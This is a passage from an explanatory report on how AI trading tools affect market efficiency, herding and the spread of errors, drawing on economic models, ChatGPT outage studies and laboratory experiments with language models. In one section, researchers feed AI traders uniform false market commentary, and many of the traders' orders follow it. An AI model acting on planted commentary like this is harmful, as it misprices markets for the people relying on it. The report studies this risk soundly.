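3. Suppose the price fully reveals whatever any investor has found out. An investor who paid nothing can then look at the price and know as much as the fund does.
4. The fund has no advantage over that investor and can't recover its $50,000, so it stops counting lorries. Every other fund does the same.
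5. Nobody has now found anything out, so the price can't be revealing it. The supposition in step 3 contradicts itself.

The problem goes away if the price reveals only part of what people have found out. Noise traders make this possible, because when the price falls, an onlooker can't tell whether the sellers had counted lorries or needed cash. If funds that count lorries earn $80,000 from it, more funds start counting, their trades push more of the information into the price, and the gain shrinks until it only just covers the $50,000 cost of counting. The funds earn that money from the mispricing that remains. A newspaper faces a related problem when it pays for original reporting that others can repeat for free.

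AI makes the first step cheaper, because a language model can read thousands of filings for very little money. In the classic models, investors gather more information when it is cheaper, so prices should become more informative. Simonian disagrees, arguing that proprietary data, privileged access and experience will remain expensive, and that cheap searching will turn up many false patterns that investors then trade on. He also argues that it matters how alike the models are. His report is conceptual and does not test these claims.

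A simpler reason for doubt is that the Grossman–Stiglitz argument treats information as one good with one price. AI has cut the cost of analysing public records, but someone still has to collect information that isn't in them, for example by counting lorries outside a warehouse. Whether prices become more informative therefore depends on how the cheaper information affects investors' use of information that is still expensive to collect.

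### How better analysis can hide new facts

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who can all see the same public record of past prices, company payouts and economic indicators. Each investor also has an imperfect private clue, such as learning on a visit to a supplier that its orders are unexpectedly strong. A more powerful AI extracts more information from the public record but has no extra data.

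In the simplest version of the model, the number of extra shares an investor buys for each extra unit of good news in the clue is

∂h/∂s = β / (γ × v)

Here h is the investor's holding and s is the clue. β is how much the clue changes the investor's forecast, v is the uncertainty that remains, and γ is the investor's caution about risk. Better analysis of public records lowers β, because the clue adds less to what the investor already knows, and a lower β makes the investor trade less on the clue. But better analysis also lowers v, and a more certain investor takes bigger positions.

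An example shows which effect is larger, though it leaves out what the investor learns from the price itself. Suppose that after a simple analysis of the public record, the investor's uncertainty about the company's condition has a variance of 1. The error in the clue and the part of the payoff due to luck each have a variance of 1 too, and γ is 1. Then β is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The clue reduces the variance of the investor's uncertainty about the company to 0.5, so v is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and the investor buys 0.33 shares per unit of clue.

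If a better AI cuts the uncertainty left by the public record to 0.5, β falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33 and v falls to 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, so the investor buys only 0.25 shares. Even with a better forecast, the investor trades less on the one fact that nobody else has.

An onlooker sees only the price, which reflects both trades based on clues and noise traders' random orders. When investors trade less on their clues, the random orders hide more of the information in those clues. Shimao measures this with the precision of new information, which is higher when private news is easier to distinguish from unrelated trading. In a numerical version of the market, precision falls from 2.47 before advanced AI arrives to 2.26 when investors first use it and 2.07 after they have retrained their programs, a total drop of about 16 percent.

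The second drop, from 2.26 to 2.07, happens because the new trades change prices, which are part of the public record that all forecasting programs learn from. Investors who never bought the stronger AI also retrain on this altered history, and they too trade less on their private clues. In one of Shimao's examples, these investors account for much of the extra loss. Better forecasts of risk make investors trade more boldly, but in Shimao's experiments with neural networks this offset only some of the decline.

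### What the price still passes on

The same trades can make the price more useful to people who can't analyse the public record well. To show this, Shimao splits what an observer learns from a price into two parts. Let θ be the company's condition and p the price. F is what a modest program can extract from public records, and U is everything a powerful one can extract, including F. I(θ; p | F) is the amount by which seeing the price reduces uncertainty about θ for somebody who already has F. Then:

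I(θ; p | F) = I(θ; p | U) + [I(θ; U | F) − I(θ; U | F, p)]

I(θ; p | U) is new information, which is what the price adds even for somebody who has already done the most powerful analysis. The part in square brackets is shared analysis, which is how much less useful that analysis becomes to an observer who has already seen the price, because the price already reflects some of its conclusions.

The equation holds because the total uncertainty removed is the same whether the observer sees the price first or does the analysis first. Suppose the price removes 30 units of uncertainty for the limited observer, and the powerful analysis would then remove 22 more, for a total of 52. If the analysis came first and removed 40 units, the price would remove the remaining 12. The price's 30 units therefore consist of 12 units of new information and 40 − 22 = 18 units of shared analysis.

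As advanced AI spreads through the numerical market, the new information in the price falls by about 13 percent, while the total that a limited observer learns from the price rises by about 36 percent. In the invented units, new information would fall from 12 to 10.4 and the limited observer's total would rise from 30 to 40.8, so shared analysis would have to rise from 18 to 30.4. The two percentages have different bases, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The change helps an investor who can't read a balance sheet but hurts one who has already analysed everything public, because that investor now learns less from the price.

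When investors retrain, the loss of new information grows and the limited observer gains less. Advanced AI also becomes less valuable to buy as more investors have it, because the price already reflects some of what the AI would have worked out. This is the Grossman–Stiglitz argument applied to computing power. In the same numerical market, the benefit of upgrading falls by more than half.

### How far Shimao's evidence goes

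Shimao's results come from several kinds of evidence, and they don't all support the same claim:

| Evidence | What it supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems | An AI upgrade makes investors trade less on their clues when they first use it, and the loss of new information can happen together with the gain for limited observers | The first result requires the clues to concern whatever drives the payoff; otherwise the effect can go either way |
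| Numerical calculation | The sizes given above: precision of 2.47, 2.26 and 2.07, and changes of 13 and 36 percent | The sizes depend on the settings of the invented market |
| Neural networks trading in a simulated market | Wider adoption made the price 12.4 percent more helpful to a limited forecaster and 6.8 percent less helpful to an advanced one | The results describe a fixed number of retraining rounds, and with fresh data the networks kept drifting |
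| US company data | Market prices help a weak forecaster more than a strong one | The test has no measure of who was using AI |
| Language models | A newer model changes its forecast less in response to a private clue | The models made forecasts and did not trade |

For the test on US data, Shimao built two programs that forecast companies' quarterly earnings relative to analysts' estimates. The weaker one used a short history of public data, and the stronger one used a longer history and could find more complex patterns. Shimao then gave both programs the share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return. Across 58,807 company-quarters not used in training, this information reduced the weaker program's squared forecasting error by 0.60 percent and the stronger one's by 0.14 percent.

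We would expect this if people who can't do the analysis themselves can learn from prices what others have found. But they could presumably do that in any market where some investors are better analysts than others, with or without AI. The test doesn't compare periods or companies with more and less AI trading, so it isn't evidence that AI has reduced the new information in real prices. Both improvements are also very small.

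Shimao tested language models by giving GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol identical anonymous financial data on 50 company-quarters, along with a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings surprise. When the data included past share returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6 percent less than the older model's in response to the private estimate. This gap was nearly twice as large as the gap without past returns. The result supports the first step in Shimao's argument, that a more capable forecaster relies less on private information.

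### Next year's earnings and those after

In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You studied real investors to test whether AI changes how far ahead a fund looks. Their sample was 3,642 actively managed US share funds from 2010 to 2023. They counted a fund as an AI fund from the quarter it first hired a manager with AI expertise. To find these managers, they had a language model read managers' published biographies, then checked its answers by hand. By 2023 there were 172 AI funds, about 8 percent of the sample.

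The study tests whether a fund's trades anticipate changes in a company's earnings. If a fund buys a stock and the company's earnings then rise, the fund probably had useful information or analysed the company well. AI funds' trades were more closely related than other funds' trades to earnings changes one to four quarters ahead, and less closely related to earnings changes nine to twelve quarters ahead.

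Funds that hire AI experts may already have differed from other funds, so Huang and You matched each one with a similar fund that did not hire them. Before adoption, quarterly turnover was about 60 percent of the portfolio in the AI funds and 61 percent in the others. Afterwards it rose to about 81 percent in the AI funds and stayed about the same in the others. The shift towards near-term earnings also appeared among stocks that a fund held both before and after adoption, so a change in which companies the funds owned does not explain it.

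Huang and You give two reasons for the shift. Machine learning needs many examples, and even decades of data contain few independent examples of earnings three years ahead. Near-term information also pays sooner, because a fund that correctly predicts next quarter's profit can sell within weeks, while one with a good three-year forecast has to hold the shares through years of unrelated shocks.

When AI funds owned more of a company's shares, its share price predicted earnings better over the next four quarters but worse nine to twelve quarters ahead. The same pattern appeared at companies where an existing shareholder adopted AI, which makes it less likely that AI funds had picked companies whose prices already followed this pattern.

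The main weakness is that hiring an AI expert is an imperfect sign of using AI. A new manager may bring a faster trading style unrelated to the technology. Two further tests help address this because they use dates when a manager's personal style would not have changed. The shift became stronger at existing AI funds after Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It also became stronger for particular companies when satellite images of their sites became available to investors.

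Most of the sample predates ChatGPT, so the study is mainly about older machine learning. Language models might be better at the qualitative parts of long-term analysis, such as judging a company's managers, which Huang and You list among the weaknesses of the older methods. But machine-written news mostly reports quarterly results, which would still draw attention toward the short term.

The study shows actual market prices becoming more informative about one thing and less informative about another, which a single measure of efficiency would miss. It doesn't test Shimao's mechanism, because it doesn't separate private clues from the analysis of public records.

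The change also affected companies' decisions. Managers often use their share price to judge whether expansion is worthwhile, but research spending and capital investment responded less to share prices at companies with more AI-fund ownership. Huang and You point out that this need not mean worse investment, since managers who notice that the price has become a poorer guide to the long term can rely more on their own knowledge.

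## Herding when investors consult the same models

Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, define herding as ignoring one's own information and imitating other investors. Investors in Shimao's model do not herd in this sense, because those with better software trade less on their private information but do not copy anyone. Hansen and Lee note that recent discussions of AI often use the word more broadly, for any case in which investors with similar tools make similar trades. Most of the evidence on AI concerns this broader sense.

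### How a cascade starts

Suppose a share is worth either $100 or $0, with equal odds, and its price stays at $50. Investors arrive one at a time. Each has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time, and each can see what earlier investors did.

1. The first investor has a good clue, so the share is worth $70 on average. The investor buys.
2. The second also has a good clue and buys.
3. The third has a bad clue. But the two purchases reveal two good clues, and the bad clue cancels only one of them. The share is still worth $70 on average, so the third investor buys too.
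4. The fourth learns nothing from the third purchase, because the third investor would have bought with either clue. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and buys whatever their own clue says. So does everyone after that.

Economists call this an information cascade. If the share is worthless and each clue has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, there is a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two clues are both wrong. Hundreds of later investors may then hold mostly correct clues that never affect a trade, even though each investor made the best choice available.

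A price that moves freely prevents this cascade. If the dealer raises the price after each purchase to reflect what the purchase reveals, the price is $84.48 after two purchases. The third investor still values the share at $70 and so sells, and the price then reflects the bad clue.

Cascades become possible again when the dealer doubts that the buyers know anything. In one version of the game Hansen and Lee use, the dealer thinks there is only a 15 percent chance of any news, so two purchases raise the price to just $58. An investor who knows there is news values the share at about $69 even with a bad clue, and so buys. This kind of herding depends on the price lagging behind what other people's trades reveal.

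### Acting alike without copying

Investors can also make the same trade without paying attention to one another. Suppose a thousand shareholders sell their shares in the snack maker Inventure because it reported an unexpected loss. Each would have sold even if the others had not. The price falls towards what the company is worth and stays there.

Suppose a thousand investors separately ask the same chatbot about Inventure's 2014 results. The chatbot fails to exclude the one-off gains and tells all of them that the company beat expectations, so they buy after a disappointing quarter. The price rises and later falls back. Again, the investors did not copy one another, but this time they all acted on the same mistake.

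| | What investors act on | If they couldn't see other people's trades | If the chatbot went offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Other investors' trades | They would act on their own information | Little would change |
| Reacting to the same true news | The company's results | Little would change | Little would change |
| Sharing a model's mistake | One wrong answer, given to each of them separately | Little would change | They would make different mistakes, which partly cancel out |

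Share prices alone don't reliably show which of these has happened, which is also why the rise in comovement after AP's rollout was hard to interpret. A test needs something that changes only one column of the table. Outages of a popular chatbot are natural experiments that come close to this.

### Two readings of ChatGPT outages

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied US shares during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell significantly, and fell more for companies that had just released news.

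The size of the drop is uncertain. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, SMU, puts it at roughly 10 percent of average volume, while another SMU article gives roughly 6 percent. Chong also reports that the marked decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage. This suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest information before trading, because programs that placed orders through it would have stopped immediately.

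During the outages, prices also varied less, and individual trades moved them less. Cheng, Lin and Zhao take this as a sign that fewer informed investors were trading. They also found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. An earlier version, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), used the change in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much AI-assisted trading it attracted. Companies that attract a lot of it may differ in other ways too, so the long-run result is less certain than the drop in volume.

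Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion from 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. The study covers 2,340 US stocks that small investors trade actively, and compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. It identifies retail trades by prices that include fractions of a cent, as Blankespoor and colleagues did when studying AP's stories. Retail volume fell by 5.6 percent during outages.

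According to He, ChatGPT acts as a "belief homogenizer". When ChatGPT was down, three measures of disagreement among investors in the same stock rose, and stocks moved together less. The strongest common movement within an industry accounted for 20.8 percent of the variation in five-minute returns at normal times, but only 14.1 percent during outages. Volatility also fell during outages, by 9 percent overall. The company-specific part fell by 12 percent, the industry-wide part by 21 percent and the market-wide part by 28 percent.

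An old idea about noise traders helps explain why it matters when investors consult the same models. If a thousand small investors make unrelated mistakes, their orders mostly cancel out, but if they all get similar answers from one chatbot, their mistakes add up and move many stocks at once. Investors can't avoid the resulting risk by holding more stocks.

| | Cheng, Lin and Zhao | Xiaoxue He |
|---|---|---|
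| Outages | 8, from February to August 2023 | 21, in 2023 and 2024 |
| Trading during outages | Total volume fell by roughly 6 or 10 percent | Retail volume fell by 5.6 percent |
| Effect of a trade on the price | Smaller | 15 percent smaller |
| Explanation | Investors lost a tool that helped them trade on information | Small investors stopped acting on similar answers |
| Prices afterwards | AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run | At normal times, prices partly reverse after heavy retail selling |

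### Whether both readings can hold

The two studies mostly agree on what happens when ChatGPT goes down but disagree about why. Both find that trading falls, prices swing less and each trade moves the price less.

The dealer in the first section's example charges more when some customers know more. If ChatGPT makes some customers better informed, an outage should make trading cheaper, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao's reading implies. The explanation from He starts with small investors' tendency to buy shares that have just fallen and sell shares that have just risen, which helps other traders find somebody to take the opposite side. This tendency was much stronger during outages, so He concludes that ChatGPT normally draws small investors away from it and towards whatever everyone else is looking at.

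Both explanations could be right, since they seem to concern different investors. Chong reports that in Cheng, Lin and Zhao's data, volume fell more among institutions than among retail investors, whereas the study by He excluded stocks with little retail trading.

The two readings also cover different lengths of time. Suppose a fund uses ChatGPT to analyze a filing and sells, correctly moving the price from $10 to $9.50. Small investors then get a negative answer from the same chatbot and sell too, pushing the price to $9.30 before it returns to $9.50 by the end of the week. The final price is more informative than it would have been without ChatGPT, although it temporarily fell too far.

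The balance may also have shifted as more people used ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* sets out a model in which AI adds information to investors' orders but also makes their errors more alike, so market efficiency first rises with adoption and then declines. In the paper's data, the gains at the most exposed companies peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, or around mid-October 2023. All eight of Cheng, Lin and Zhao's outages came before that date, while He's sample continues to the end of 2024. This difference in timing would reconcile the studies, but He's main estimates pool the two years, so they can't show whether the harm appeared only later.

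The evidence that people use ChatGPT to trade is stronger than the evidence that this does harm. In one study, heavy selling by small investors at normal times was followed by slightly lower prices for about 15 minutes and by higher prices three to five days later, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. This pattern was weaker during ChatGPT outages, but most of those estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level. The reversal appeared only for selling. The study argues that selling is the cleaner test because people can sell only what they own and so think harder about it.

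The effect may be the opposite for buying. The paper reports no significant effect of outages in that case, but the results that He presented at a conference in June 2026 include one. Three days after small investors had bought heavily during an outage, returns were lower than after heavy buying at normal times. If that estimate is right, ChatGPT was helping buyers.

Other results in the paper also don't fit the word "herding" well. If a chatbot were sending small investors in the same direction, their orders should be more lopsided when it is available, with many more buyers than sellers or the reverse. He found no significant change in lopsidedness, but the balance between buying and selling fluctuated less from one interval to the next when ChatGPT was available. The three measures of disagreement are also indirect, because they all infer it from unusually heavy trading, which can have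 other causes.

The 28 percent fall in market-wide volatility is surprisingly large for an event that removed about a twentieth of retail trading. Market-wide volatility is the same for every stock at a given moment, so studying 2,340 stocks adds little precision. The estimate depends on 21 outages that lasted 101 minutes on average, and a few quiet afternoons could have affected it a lot. Company news doesn't explain the drop in retail trading, which remained after excluding all observations on days with such news. A test that treated each outage as if it had happened a day earlier found no significant effect on retail trading, although both estimates were negative, like the real ones.

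The study had no data on individual accounts or on what investors asked ChatGPT and what it answered. It therefore can't show that ChatGPT users made the trades in question, or that different users received similar answers. Some investors may also have switched to another chatbot during outages, which would make the estimates too small.

Research with other data has produced mixed results. The study of Chinese chatbot queries described earlier did record what people typed. One of its researchers told CUHK Business School that the answers echo the market's existing mood and have no independent influence on trading, though users who trust them may act on them together. UB School of Management reports that after ChatGPT's release, small investors' orders became more lopsided at companies whose filings AI could explain well, and that AI affected trading on good news more than trading on bad news.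 He found neither the lopsidedness nor an effect concentrated among buyers. He also cites research by Even-Tov and colleagues, which found that Italy's ChatGPT ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. ChatGPT therefore seems to have helped people diversify.

### Language models in a herding game

Laboratory experiments can supply the information that market data lack, because the experimenter decides what each participant knows. Hansen and Lee repeated an earlier experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London played the cascade game described above. They replaced the people with four language models: two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 series, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model received a private clue, saw the earlier trades and had to buy, sell or do nothing.

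In the version where the price fully reflects each trade, traders do best by always following their own clue. The models did so in 61 percent of decisions and the professionals in 46 percent. In the version with the doubtful dealer, the figures were 97 and 51 percent. Across both versions, the models ignored their clues in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with around 20 percent for the professionals. When the models traded regardless of their clue, they traded against the crowd.

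In the version with the doubtful dealer, copying others was the most profitable choice in just over a third of the models' decisions, but they never chose it. This result therefore doesn't show that they are level-headed. Hansen and Lee asked the models for their reasons and found that in nearly two-thirds of cases the models had worked out the share's value from their own clue alone.

In one case the price had fallen to 15.52, and a model with an unfavorable clue bought because it valued the share at 30. It should have sold, because in this version the price already reflected what other traders knew, and combining that price with one more unfavorable clue gives a value of about 7. A value of 30 would have been right if nobody else had traded.

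Hansen and Lee then told the models when copying would be profitable. In the version with the doubtful dealer, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that tunes a model to maximise trading profits could therefore make it herd more.

Another variation shows how one model can lead many users into the same error. The original game used white for a good clue and blue for a bad one. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, the models bought on bad news and sold on good news in a quarter of all decisions. Nearly all of these errors came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got every decision wrong. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost unaffected. Investors who all relied on the older model would have made identical mistakes without knowing of one another, so a low herding score does not rule out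 shared errors.

The game also gives every model a separate private clue, whereas investors who ask a chatbot about a company mostly supply the same public information, or none. All four models are also old now. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading systems, compares Hansen and Lee's result with Fin-Bias, a study in which models copied analysts' ratings from the text they were given. The survey concludes that nobody has tested which behaviour would dominate in live markets. Measures of herding exist for funds and other investors, but the survey found no study that applied them to AI systems trading real money.

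### Six models and the same headlines

The claim that AI makes investors think alike assumes that different people get similar answers from it. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, tested this assumption with 133,867 headlines about 3,895 US companies from 2023 and 2024. They gave each headline to models from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Each model classified the news as good or bad for the share price over the next day, week and month, and scored it from 0 to 100.

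One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and moving to a licensing partnership. Four models rated this as good for the next day's price, while OpenAI's and Google's rated it as bad. For the next month's price, OpenAI's and Google's models rated it as good, Mistral's rated it as bad, and the other three answered that they didn't know.

AMC was probably a harder case than most. The standard deviation of the six scores averaged 8.4 points for the next day, which is about the spread of three models that answer 50, 50 and 65, and 14.6 points for the next week. For both periods, the models' scores differed less for complicated news than for simple news, but this was not true over a month.

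Much of the disagreement came from different reasoning. For the headlines the models disagreed on most, Cheng, Hu and Li extracted a short chain of cause and effect from each model's explanation. Models that reached the same verdict gave more similar causes than models that reached different verdicts.

Disagreement between the models also helped predict returns and trading volume. When it was one standard deviation higher, trading volume was 4.6 percent higher the next day and, after the first day, the stock's return over the rest of the week was 0.12 percent lower. Cheng, Hu and Li explain the lower returns with the economist Edward Miller's 1977 argument that betting against a share is harder than buying it. When opinions differ, optimists therefore have more influence on the price and push it too high, and it then drifts down.

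The link between language models' disagreement about a headline and later returns was 67 percent weaker during ChatGPT outages, so at least some investors were probably acting on the models' output. If the link existed only because people disagree about the same headlines, the outages should not have weakened it.

These results seem to conflict with He's, since one study finds that AI spreads different opinions and the other that it removes them. Market shares explain part of the difference. Cheng, Hu and Li's measure of disagreement gives the six models equal weight, but investors don't use them equally. In the paper's 2025 figures, ChatGPT had 59.7 percent of US chatbot users. Copilot, which also runs on OpenAI's models, had 14.4 percent, Gemini had 13.5 percent, and other services had much smaller shares. If each person used only one chatbot, two randomly chosen users would have had about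 a 57 percent chance of relying on models from the same company.

Models can disagree about a day's headline and still favour the same shares. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) describes ChatGPT putting most of a portfolio into large technology companies, with signs of a similar pattern in other chatbots.

### Why more models don't average out their errors

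*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) explains why using several models protects against any one model's mistakes less well than one might expect. The paper splits each trader's action into two parts. If a share trades at $100 and is worth $120, the corrective part is the buying that responds to the $20 gap. The other part comes from everything else that influences the trader, such as a liking for shares that have been rising.

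If these leftover parts were independent, they would cancel out in a large crowd. If they are correlated, some of the error remains however large the crowd is. For N traders whose leftover parts each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the crowd's average is

Var(average) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The formula comes from adding N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, then dividing the total by N². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second, ρσ², stays the same. Ross and colleagues call it the risk floor.

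To estimate the floor, they gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's answers that the gap explained and compared what was left. One model's leftover variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of about 0.48. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

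| Number of models | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Eight models therefore reduce the variance to about 0.011, whereas eight independent ones would reduce it to less than 0.003. Adding another 992 models barely reduces the variance further.

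A correlation of 0.48 also shows how the models can share errors and still disagree as much as Cheng, Hu and Li found. Roughly half of the leftover variance is common to the models and remains after averaging. The rest produces their different judgments of a headline.

Pairs of models that were more capable on general tests had more similar leftover answers. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. They did not test why more capable models are more alike, but suggest that better models trained on overlapping data may detect the same features, or that training on human preferences may push them towards the same kinds of answer.

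This result depends on only 21 pairs drawn from seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the statistical support is weaker than it looks. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in every scenario, which removes some random variation and makes the models look more alike than single answers would.

The leftover part also may not consist entirely of mistakes. The scenarios included analysts' views, which a trader might reasonably take into account. If several good models respond to those views in the same way, part of the measured correlation is a sensible reaction to the same information. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that leftover actions can be well reasoned. The floor therefore measures how much the models act alike for reasons other than the price gap, and only the market simulations show whether that does harm.

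### Accurate information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues built a simulated market for one stock, with a market maker, AI traders and noise traders. The stock's true value was 100 for the first third of the simulation, then jumped to 120, and later fell to 90. In each run, all the AI traders used the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They received the current price, the recent price history, their own holdings and an imprecise estimate of the stock's true value.

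With all three models, prices tracked the true value better as AI traders replaced noise traders. When every trader was an AI, the average distance between price and value ranged from 1.33 for Gemini to 2.10 for Sonnet. The models differed because Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, and Sonnet placed the smallest. Prices in Sonnet's market therefore took longer to catch up after jumps in value, even though Sonnet is the most capable of the three on general tests. It helped in this setting that all the traders acted alike, but the experiment had given them an estimate of the true value, which real investors don't get.

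In another experiment, every AI trader also received eight market comments in each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the AI traders still kept the price closer to its true value than noise traders did. In the hostile version, all eight comments said that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the traders to act on a lower figure.

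When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, traders should have bought. A trader who believed the commentary would have valued the share at about 92 to 96 and sold. With neutral comments, all of the AI traders' orders pushed the price in the right direction. With false comments, only 54 percent of Haiku's orders, 68 percent of Gemini's and 42 percent of Sonnet's did. Tracking error rose with the number of AI traders. In a market with no noise traders, it was five to seven times as large as in a market made up entirely of noise traders, who knew nothing about the share but did not all make the same mistake.

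None of this was herding in Hansen and Lee's sense, because the traders had no need to watch one another. It was also not quite a model's own mistake, because the models were passing on an error in the commentary. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, by Song, tests the effect of a shared source by varying how many documents AI traders have in common. The traders used past cryptocurrency prices, could not communicate and looked up documents before each decision. As the proportion of shared documents rose from none to all, the average correlation between the traders' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41, and this effect did not depend on the documents being false. Their combined positions became more volatile, and their profits did not systematically improve.

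Ross and colleagues' simulations are small. The researchers ran each setting five times with accurate information and three times with the commentary, in a market with a single stock and no human traders who might have noticed a wrong price and profited from correcting it. The commentary was also an extreme case, because all the traders saw the same false claims in every round and nothing contradicted them. Some of the similarity between traders came from the design, since they began with identical holdings and so ran out of cash or shares at similar moments. The researchers also did not vary the number of traders to check whether the risk floor appears in a working market.

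The finding that seems most likely to carry over to real markets is that the tendency to act alike improved prices when the shared information was accurate and damaged them when it was false. The factor of five to seven is specific to this simulation, and it would be smaller if investors read different sources or distrusted claims that contradict the company's accounts.

Ross and colleagues also point out that each firm gains from using the most capable model it can get, although the market might be steadier if firms used a wider range of models. Shimao found that an upgrade loses value as more traders adopt it, which suggests that the incentive to use the best model may weaken, although traders in the simulated markets still had a reason to upgrade.

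## How an error spreads through news and prices

Ross and colleagues fed the same false comments to every AI trader in their simulated market. In real markets, an error usually starts with one person or program and spreads as people and software repeat it.

### Four errors that look alike on a chart

Suppose shares in a snack maker fall from $10 to $7 in five minutes and are back at $9.90 an hour later. The price chart can't show which of these (invented) events caused the fall:

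| | What happened | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A data clerk enters a loss of $1.30 a share when the company reported 13 cents | The number |
| Old story taken for new | An article about the company's loss in 2016 reappears under today's date | The date |
| True statement misread | Asked about closing a factory, the chief executive says the board will decide, and a headline announces that the company is considering closure | The meaning |
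| Fabrication | Somebody invents a press release announcing bankruptcy | Everything, on purpose |

Only the fabrication requires someone who intends to deceive. This section covers the other errors, which can happen when everyone acts in good faith. The wrong number can be checked against the company's filing, the old story against an archive, and the misread statement against a recording of the chief executive.

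### From a mistake to a price

An error of this kind typically passes through six steps. Take a rumour that a larger rival may buy the snack maker:

1. **Origin.** An interviewer asks the chief executive about a sale and gets an empty answer. Somebody turns it into a headline that the company is considering one.
2. **First relay.** An account that many traders follow copies the headline, without a link to the interview.
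3. **Apparent confirmation.** Other accounts and a news site carry the same words, and a trader who sees them in four places takes them for four reports.
4. **Trade.** People and programs buy the shares.
5. **The price move becomes news.** A television presenter wonders why the shares have jumped, finds the headline and offers it as the reason.
6. **Correction.** The company denies the story, the price falls back, and outlets withdraw their versions at different times.

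Reporting the price move gives viewers one more apparent confirmation, so the error can go round several times before anyone telephones the company.

How much damage a false confirmation does depends on how readers count. Say the shares are worth $10 without a sale and $15 with one, and a trader puts the chance of a sale at 20 percent. The shares are then worth $11 to that trader. A chance of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose a report like this is four times as likely to appear when a company really is considering a sale as when it isn't. Seeing it should multiply the odds by 4:

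0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a chance of 50 percent

The shares are now worth $12.50 to the trader. If the trader sees five reports and treats them as independent, the odds are multiplied by 4 five times:

0.25 × 4⁵ = 256, which is a chance of 99.6 percent

That trader would pay up to $14.98. But if four of the reports copied the other one, they add no evidence, and the correct estimate is still 50 percent. Real cases often fall in between. If each of the four copying outlets had done a little checking, enough to multiply the odds by 1.5, the chance would be about 84 percent.

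To choose between these answers, the trader has to look at the reports' provenance rather than their number. Provenance is the record of where a statement first came from and who passed it on.

Some evidence suggests that professionals misjudge how new a headline is. In *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, Fedyk and Hodson (2019) asked 41 people working in finance, at firms such as Goldman Sachs and Fidelity, to rate how new headlines were on a seven-point scale. Half of the headlines were about an invented company. Some of these were new, some reworded an earlier headline, and some combined facts from several earlier ones, such as "Argosy Q3 earnings beat expectations, but design business down". The reworded and combined headlines were equally old, since participants had already seen 81.1 percent of the words in both types.

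New headlines scored 4.52 on average, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61. Seventy-two percent of participants rated recombinations as newer than reprints, and 19 percent did the opposite. The professionals were fairly good at spotting old news, but mixing the sources made it harder. Fedyk and Hodson relate this to an experiment by Enke and Zimmermann in which people ignored the overlap between reports built from the same underlying signals. Neither finding shows exactly the mistake in the calculation above, because rating a headline as new isn't the same as believing it more. But a reader who mistakes a rearranged fact for a new one will probably also count it as more evidence.

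### The tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all US trading partners, and share prices fell for days. The following Monday a false headline about a pause in the tariffs moved the whole US market. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied*, and CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) reconstructed the sequence. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* adds details from the *Wall Street Journal*. All times are New York time:

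| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | A Fox News host asks Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett says the president will decide. |
| 10:08–10:09 | Share prices begin a steep climb. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with about 700 followers, posts that Hassett says Trump is considering a pause for every country except China. |
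| 10:12 | Another trading account, T3 Live, posts the same words. Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an anonymous account with about 850,000 followers and no connection to the Bloomberg company, posts them too. |
| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear. |
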